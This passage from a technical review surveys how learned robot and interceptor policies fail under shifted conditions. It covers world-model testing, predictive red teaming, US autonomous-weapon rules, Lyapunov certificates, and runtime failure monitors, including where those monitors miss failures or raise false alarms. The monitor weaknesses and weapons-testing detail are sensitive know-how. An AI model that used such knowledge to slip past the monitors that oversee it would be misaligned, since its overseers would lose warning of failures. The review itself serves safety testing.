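With only ten runs per step, some of those changes could have been luck. If a policy's true success rate is 50% at two neighbouring steps, the measured rates will still differ by 30 points or more in about a quarter of cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured all 60 pairs again with new random seeds, without changing the selection. The size of the change differed by at most 2 points on average between two new sets of simulator runs, so luck does not explain the large changes they used.

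Seven world models then ran the same policies on the same pairs. The table shows the best result among the seven for each kind of change.

| Object change | Correct direction, best world model | Correct direction, repeated simulator runs | Smallest average error in the size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 68.5% | 100% | 46 points |
| Orientation | 59.0% | 95% | 49 points |
| Size | 75.8% | 100% | 50 points |

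In 400 of the 420 comparisons (95.2%), the world model understated how much the success rate changed. In one bottle-handling task, a policy succeeded every time with the bottle turned by −60 degrees and never at −80 degrees. Four world models predicted that success would rise between those angles, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points, so a tester who relied on any of them would have missed the cliff.

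Zhang and colleagues chose pairs with large changes, so random prediction errors are more likely to make the change look smaller than larger, and some understatement is expected. But average errors of 46 points or more are too large for this to be the main explanation. The training data may have contributed, because Zhang and colleagues adapted every world model to the simulator with expert demonstrations. These contain few failures, so the models may have learned to show objects ending up where a competent robot would put them.

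A world model's ability to compare policies is a poor guide to its accuracy at a boundary. When Zhang and colleagues compared the success rates of five policies, the world model DW05 had the highest correlation with the simulator. Yet it correctly predicted the direction of the change for only 31% of the orientation pairs and 29% of the size pairs. Accuracy also varied with the type of change. Ctrl-World was the most accurate of the seven models for size, at 75.8%, but its accuracy for orientation was only 35.9%.

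These results cover few policies and tasks, and the reference was itself a simulator. They suggest checking whether a test bed reproduces drops that testers have already measured on the real system. A large drop takes few real runs to confirm. If a policy's success rate were the same on both sides of a predicted cliff, the chance of it succeeding in five out of five runs on one side and failing in five out of five on the other would be at most 1 in 1,024.

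### Using real robots to check predictions

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compares predictions of failure with real tests under many conditions. Its method is for policies that work from camera images. An image-editing model edits images recorded in normal conditions to change the lighting, add distracting objects or alter something else in the scene. An anomaly detector fitted to the policy then measures how unusual the edited images are for it, and the method converts this measurement into a predicted success rate.

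The team checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on real robots under twelve changed conditions. The predicted and measured success rates differed by less than 19 percentage points on average. The predictions are accurate enough to show which conditions to test first on real robots, but too coarse to locate the point where success falls to 50% if it declines gradually. For interceptor A, a 19-point error would shift the estimated threshold by almost 4 m/s.

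The method also never lets the policy act in the edited scene, so it can detect that a new tablecloth makes the images unfamiliar, but it does not simulate the sequence of errors that might follow. Conditions that barely change the images, such as a heavier object or a delay in the controls, need a different test. Still, collecting new demonstrations under the conditions where the method predicted the worst performance improved the policies' performance by a factor of two to seven.

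In *Where Success Breaks*, Chen, Cao and Shou (2026) also use predicted failures for retraining. They run a policy in a digital twin, a simulated copy of a particular robot and its workspace, and record the stage at which each attempt fails. Training then favours the movements from successful stages and discourages those from the stage that failed. This identifies the stage of the task where the policy fails, such as the grasp, but not the value of a shift parameter at which failures begin.

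Their tests on real hardware show why most of the testing has to happen in a simulator. After retraining, one policy succeeded in 84.4% of 90 real attempts under familiar conditions. The 95% interval by Wilson's method, which remains sensible for rates near 0% or 100%, runs from about 76% to 90%. Even 90 attempts under a single set of conditions therefore leave an uncertainty of around 15 points. Measuring a success curve this precisely at ten settings would take 900 attempts.

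Testers can save most of that effort by using the simulator to choose the real tests. If the simulated threshold is 36 m/s and the drop is 2 m/s wide, real flights at 34 and 38 m/s would show whether the real drop is near the simulated one. If both speeds succeed or both fail, the simulator has the wrong threshold, and the testers can search for the real one with wider steps.

### What US defence rules require

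The main rule for US weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a directive reissued in 2023. It requires realistic testing to show that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries using realistic and practicable countermeasures. The weapons must also be robust enough to keep failures rare and limit their consequences. After the initial operational tests, any further change to a system requires new checks that its safety features have not degraded. The superseded version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), already had a separate enclosure on verification and testing.

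Under the directive's requirement on adversaries, testers cannot rely only on the opponent's usual behaviour. For an interceptor, a practicable countermeasure could be a faster engine, a late turn or an attack in fog. Each gives testers a shift parameter and a realistic range for it. But the directive does not set a required success rate, a number of trials or a method for finding thresholds. A programme could therefore test against an adaptive adversary in a handful of demonstration flights without locating the threshold.

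The directive may also have changed since 2023. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the defence secretary (now titled Secretary of War) to update it within 90 days and review it every year. That deadline was in early September, so a test team should confirm which version applies before writing its plan.

Broader Pentagon guidance is weaker because it is not binding. A 2021 memo sets out six principles for responsible AI, including verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked officials responsible for ten military AI projects how far they followed it. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether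 anyone would monitor their systems after deployment. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, and some projects were still at an early stage. Without monitoring, a programme could learn only from its losses that an opponent had moved past a tested threshold.

The department has recently put more emphasis on approving counter-drone systems quickly. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a memo Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. When commanders face the same threat, officials must use existing test results to speed up approval. They can also grant interim approval if testing indicates a low or manageable risk. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone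 guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth reissued the memo in November.

Reusing test results avoids duplicate work and can bring a useful defence into service sooner, which matters when attacks are already under way. The risk is that officials interpret "the same threat" too broadly. Results for an interceptor tested against propeller-driven Shaheds at 185 km/h provide almost no evidence about its performance against jet-powered versions at 500 km/h, even if both count as attack drones. If the test record includes the range of speeds tested, the threshold and its width, rather than only a pass mark, officials can see whether a new target falls outside that range.

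## Formal guarantees and warning signals

Tests cover only the conditions tried. A proof can cover every state and disturbance within stated limits, but so far only for small systems. Once a policy is in use, a monitor can check its inputs, actions or internal activity for signs that it is about to fail.

### A certificate worked by hand

The unstable vehicle from the discussion of saturation is simple enough to certify by hand. Left alone, an error of x metres grows at 2x metres per second. Suppose the policy pushes back at 6 m/s for each metre of error, up to 4 m/s, and an opponent can push at up to ε m/s in either direction, varying the push at will.

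A Lyapunov function is a measure of distance from the goal that shrinks along every path the system can take. If it shrinks everywhere on a boundary around the goal, no path can cross that boundary outwards. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system reaches the goal.

In this example, x² is a suitable function. For errors below 0.67 m, the policy has not reached its maximum output, and the error shrinks at a rate of at least 4x − ε, which is positive when x is above ε/4. For larger errors, the rate is at least 4 − 2x − ε, which is positive when x is below 2 − ε/2. A vehicle that starts less than 2 − ε/2 metres from the goal therefore settles to within about ε/4 metres of it.

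| Opponent's strongest push (m/s) | Certified starting error | Final error at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 m | 0 m |
| 1 | 1.5 m | 0.25 m |
| 2 | 1.0 m | 0.5 m |
| 2.6 | 0.7 m | 0.65 m |
| 2.7 | none | no limit |

The certified range shrinks steadily to 0.67 m, then vanishes when the push exceeds 2.67 m/s, because above that speed the opponent can drive the vehicle out of control from any start. The policy causes this limit, since an ideal policy could hold the vehicle in place against any push below 4 m/s.

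The certificate covers every pattern of pushes within its speed bound, including those of an opponent who watches the vehicle and reacts, whereas a sweep of constant speeds gives no such assurance. It guarantees nothing beyond that bound. For example, a certificate with a bound of 1 m/s guarantees recovery from an error of 1.4 m, but if the opponent pushes at 1.5 m/s, that error grows and the vehicle does not recover while the push lasts.

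For an interceptor, the target's manoeuvres correspond to the push. The bound on them, like the range of a test sweep, should cover whatever the opponent could do. A table like the one above is more useful than a single certificate because it also shows the bound at which the guarantee no longer holds.

### Checking a neural network

A neural network's output rarely follows a formula that someone can check by hand, so a verifier divides the possible states into boxes and bounds the worst case in each. Suppose ε is 1 and one box covers errors from 0.5 to 1.4 m. In that box, the error grows at up to 2.8 m/s, the opponent can add another 1 m/s, and the policy's correction is guaranteed to be only 3 m/s. The check is inconclusive because it combines the fastest growth, at one end of the box, with the weakest correction, at the other. Splitting the box at 0.95 m shows that the correction exceeds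 the total growth in both halves. The total is at most 2.9 m/s in the lower half, where the correction is at least 3 m/s, and at most 3.8 m/s in the upper half, where the correction is at least 4 m/s.

Reachability analysis uses similar bounds to follow a set of states through time. If the error starts between 1.0 and 1.2 m and the analysis approximates the motion in steps of 0.1 seconds, the error lies between 0.70 and 1.14 m after one step, between 0.34 and 1.07 m after two, and between 0.10 and 0.98 m after three. These ranges are safe if none of them includes a forbidden state.

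A tool that bounds the policy's output separately from the error would combine the largest error with the weakest correction, giving an upper limit of 1.18 m after the third step instead of 0.98 m. Each overestimate carries into the next step, so the calculated range can keep growing even while the real vehicle is converging. A Lyapunov certificate avoids this accumulation because it gives a set that the system never leaves.

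Two recent methods train a controller together with its Lyapunov function and then verify both. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the equations of motion are exact. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) allows a disturbance below a known size and proves that the system ends up near the goal. The table gives the approximate verification time, which for Wei and colleagues is the time for their slowest check.

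| System | State variables | Li and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 4 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 21 hours | 13 seconds |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 58 hours (partial proof) | 8 minutes |
| Robot arm | 8 | | 9.5 hours |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | no proof | |

The methods certified different controllers and regions, so the times don't show which verifier is faster. In both columns, verification time rises quickly as variables are added. In Wei and colleagues' results, successive additions of two variables multiplied the time by roughly 19, 38 and 68. If the next two multiplied it by 100, a ten-variable system would take about 40 days.

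A chase between two such planar quadrotors needs about ten variables if only their relative position matters. In both methods, the controller also receives the exact state. An interceptor that estimates its target's position from a camera would need a further proof that the estimation error stays within a bound.

### How far the proof falls short

The certified region is usually smaller than the region in which the controller works. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a controller that levitates an iron ball had a larger region of attraction than its proof guaranteed. The certified region can be too small because the Lyapunov function has the wrong shape, because the verifier's bounds are loose, or because the proof covers only the range used in training. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*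 (2026) extends the certified region beyond that range without retraining, but leaves systems with more variables to future work.

For their pendulum, Wei and colleagues certified 72% to 75% of the range of angles and speeds considered, compared with 23% for a standard linear controller and 29% for an earlier neural method. A suitable policy could raise the pendulum from any start in the uncertified quarter, because the motor can exert a torque of 15 newton-metres, while gravity exerts at most 9.81 and the disturbance stays below about half a newton-metre.

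For the pole on a cart, Li and colleagues certified a region with more than 330 times the volume of the previous best, equivalent to a factor of about 4.3 in each of the four variables. Their method trains the controller along with the proof, so part of the gain comes from better controllers rather than less cautious proofs.

The gap is widest for the larger quadrotors. Li and colleagues proved that the planar quadrotor never leaves a certain set of states, but not that it settles into a hover. They simulated more than a million flights of the three-dimensional quadrotor from the estimated region, and all of them converged. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate for starts sampled this way is below about 3 in a million with 95% confidence. But a search found states where the Lyapunov function did not shrink, and one such state is enough to make the proof fail, even if the flight from it converges.

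### Guarantees for observation errors and changed distributions

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against false sensor readings without analysing the network. The policy adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every reading before acting on it, and testers measure its success rate p in that mode. Suppose an attacker then alters the readings by a total of ε, calculated as the square root of the sum of squared changes over the whole rollout. The success rate remains at least

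Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A success rate of 95% can fall no lower than 74% if ε equals σ, and no lower than 36% if ε is twice σ. The same formula gives a certified bound on reward if "success" means that the total reward exceeds some level.

The formula also limits how steep a cliff can be. Success cannot fall from 90% to 10% unless the readings change by a total of at least 2.56σ. This limit is weak for long rollouts because small changes add up. A constant offset on one sensor for 200 steps produces a total change about 14 times the offset, so an offset of 0.18σ could be enough to cause that drop. More noise makes the guarantee stronger but usually makes the policy worse. The method needs only test rollouts, so it works for networks of any size. However, it covers altered readings, not a faster target.

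Herceg and Antunes bound a controller's average cost when the disturbances in use differ from those in training. Their theorem applies to a controller drawn at random from a trained distribution of controllers, and holds with probability 1 − δ over the choice of training data. The average cost in use is at most the sum of three terms: the average cost on the n training samples, the penalty Lρ for the shift, and an allowance for limited data,

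√(2σ²(K + ln(n/δ))/(n − 1)).

Here σ describes how much the cost varies, and K measures how far training moved the distribution of controllers from the one chosen beforehand. The training samples must be independent, and extreme costs must be about as rare as under a normal distribution.

Suppose the cost is the miss distance, with a training average of 0.30 m and σ = 0.1 m. With L = 3, ρ = 0.08, K = 10, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.30 + 0.24 + 0.02, or 0.56 m. Ten times as much data would cut the last term to below 0.01 m but leave the 0.24 m shift penalty unchanged. The bound also implies that at most 19% of runs can miss by more than 3 m, because a larger share would push the average above 0.56 m.

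Herceg and Antunes tested the theorem on a linear system with two state variables over ten steps. The ordinary bound, which assumes no shift, was too low for every amount of training data tested, while the robust bound held. The radius ρ was 0.08, and each of the 22 disturbance values in a rollout had a standard deviation of 0.02. The robust bound therefore allows a shift of four standard deviations in one value, or of 0.85 standard deviations in each of the 22 values at once.

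The radius measures the average change over all rollouts, so a radius of 0.08 covers a change of 8 in 1% of rollouts if the other 99% stay the same. But an opponent who controls every rollout could make that change in all of them, which would require a radius of 8. That would raise the shift penalty from 0.24 m to 24 m, and the guarantee would have no practical value.

### Alarms during a rollout

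Policies often cope with unfamiliar situations, so warning systems have to pick out the ones a policy can't handle. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a system that combines two signals for robots trained on demonstrations.

FIPER raises an alarm only if two signals have both been high over a recent window of steps. The first comes from an out-of-distribution detector, which measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. FIPER trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network on data from successful rollouts. The two networks' outputs are similar on familiar images and tend to diverge on unfamiliar ones. For the second signal, FIPER samples many possible action sequences for the same observation and measures how scattered they are. It uses entropy instead of variance because a policy that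 can pass an obstacle on either side may produce widely spread actions without being unreliable.

Conformal calibration sets the alarm threshold from earlier successful rollouts. Suppose testers record the highest score in each of M successful rollouts and use the largest as the threshold. If a new successful rollout comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the M + 1, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/(M + 1). This is about 2% with 50 rollouts and 9% with ten.

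This guarantee limits false alarms under familiar conditions but does not ensure that the system will detect failures. Römer and colleagues calibrated on 50 successful rollouts for each of three simulated tasks and ten for each of two real-world tasks, and averaged their results over target false-alarm rates of 1% to 10%. Ten rollouts are too few to guarantee most of those rates without further assumptions. The researchers also trained the image detector on the calibration rollouts, which violates the proof's assumptions, though they report that this worked well in practice.

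| Threshold | Guarantee applies | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band around the average score | yes | 72% | 84% | 47% of the time limit |
| Constant | yes | 59% | 87% | 45% |
| Separate quantile for each step | no | 91% | 65% | 30% |

The threshold that catches the most failures has no guarantee and interrupts about a third of successful rollouts. These include successes under altered conditions, which the guarantee would not cover anyway.

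The usefulness of the alarms depends on how often the policy fails. If it fails in 5% of rollouts, the third threshold would catch about 46 failures in 1,000 rollouts and interrupt about 333 successes, so almost nine in ten alarms would be false. If it fails in half of rollouts, only 28% of alarms would be false. An operator who learned to ignore the alarms at ordinary speeds might keep ignoring them after a target's speed had passed the performance cliff.

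Disagreement among several networks trained on the same task is another possible warning sign, but only if the networks don't all make the same mistake. In the sensor experiments of Lemmel and colleagues, an offset of 0.1 in one joint angle stopped a simulated four-legged robot from walking. Networks that all relied on that reading could have agreed on a wrong action.

A controller can also respond to a warning by widening its safety margins. The controller in *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (Nuchkrua and Boonto, 2026) widens them in proportion to its surprise, which is higher the less likely the latest observation was under its model. The safety proof assumes that the error in the controller's estimate of its situation stays bounded while the model adapts. An abrupt change in an opponent's behavior could violate that assumption.

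### Monitoring a network's internal activity

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, looked for warnings of failure in the internal activity of the robot policy OpenVLA. They ran it on five LIBERO tasks, with 100 rollouts per condition, and recorded one layer's activity at every step. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle cut the policy's success rate from 57% to 17%.

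They tested two monitors of this activity. The direction monitor averages the activity in failed and successful rollouts separately, then scores each step by how far its activity lies along the line between the two averages. The logistic probe learns to recognise steps shortly before a failure. As a baseline, they slightly altered the image several times and measured how much the policy's actions differed.

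The main measure was AUROC, the same measure as the AUC of Kim's risk model. Here it compares the last 15 steps before a failure with earlier steps of failed rollouts, and random guessing still scores 0.5.

| Monitor | AUROC with the image partly covered |
|---|---|
| Action disagreement | 0.496 |
| Direction monitor, three layers | 0.585 to 0.666 |
| Logistic probe, three layers | 0.801 to 0.972 |

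The probe's best score is weak evidence that it can predict new failures. Mahato and Ren fitted and tested it on the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so it could score well by matching familiar rollouts. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the best probe's AUROC fell to 0.689, even though the tasks and starting positions were the same.

Both monitors also raised too many alarms. When the robot paused during each alarm, the direction monitor at layer 8 raised 6.99 alarms per rollout with the image partly covered and 4.05 with a clear image, so an operator could tell little from the number of alarms about whether anything was wrong. The layer-16 probe separated the conditions better, raising 10.02 alarms with the image partly covered and 3.32 with a clear image.

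The choice of threshold probably explains many of the false alarms. Mahato and Ren set it so that 5% of the steps in clear rollouts exceeded it. At that rate, a 400-step rollout has about 20 steps over the threshold even when nothing is wrong. If steps were independent, keeping false alarms to 5% of rollouts would require a rate of about 0.01% per step. FIPER's guaranteed thresholds control the false-alarm rate for the whole rollout, which is closer to what an operator needs.

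Early alarms are not necessarily useful warnings either. The direction monitor's alarms came on average about 400 steps before the recorded failure, but the monitor may have detected the rectangle, which covered the image from the start, or raised one of its frequent false alarms, long before the robot was in trouble.

Scattered actions were a useful sign of failure in FIPER's tests, while action disagreement was no better than guessing with OpenVLA. These results are compatible because Römer and colleagues tested whether a signal separates failed rollouts from successful ones, while Mahato and Ren compared early and late steps within failed rollouts. A signal that is high throughout every failed rollout would do well in the first comparison and score 0.5 in the second. The methods also differ, with FIPER sampling several action sequences from one image and the OpenVLA baseline altering the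 image.

### Whether a signal rises before the cliff

A warning signal can come before failure within a single rollout, or it can rise as conditions approach the threshold while most rollouts still succeed. There is some evidence for the first kind. FIPER often raised its alarm well before the time limit, and the language-model agents' written summaries typically failed two steps before their first invalid action. The second kind would be more useful to operators near a cliff, because it could show that a slightly faster target would cause the agent to fail.

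None of these studies measures a warning signal at several values of a shift parameter, both below and above a policy's threshold. Römer and colleagues compare normal conditions with altered ones, and Mahato and Ren test each image change at only one strength. Lemmel and colleagues come closest, steadily increasing sensor noise until a simulated robot collapses. They report how far the robot travelled but not whether the networks' disagreement rose before the collapse.

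Some kinds of cliff should give a measurable warning. In the certified vehicle, a steady push of 1 m/s leaves an error of 0.25 m, and a push of 2.6 m/s leaves 0.65 m. Under the larger push, the policy uses 3.9 of its 4 m/s, so an engineer could detect that it is near its limit while every rollout still succeeds. Recovery from small disturbances also slows near a loss of stability. If each step multiplies an error by 0.9, the error halves in about 7 steps, but at 0.99 it takes about 69. Independent fatal errors may give no warning except a rising failure rate.

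To test a signal, researchers could freeze a policy, run it at closely spaced speeds up to and beyond its threshold, and record the signal separately for successful and failed rollouts. A useful signal would rise among the successful rollouts by more than its normal variation between rollouts, and would do so before the success rate fell. For interceptor B, whose success holds at 95% up to 33 m/s, the signal would have to rise noticeably by that speed.

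A signal that passed this test might still fail against an opponent who jumps straight to a speed beyond the cliff or finds a weakness the policy doesn't detect. For example, an alarm based on KataGo's estimated chance of winning would usually have come too late to save its stones from the ring attack.
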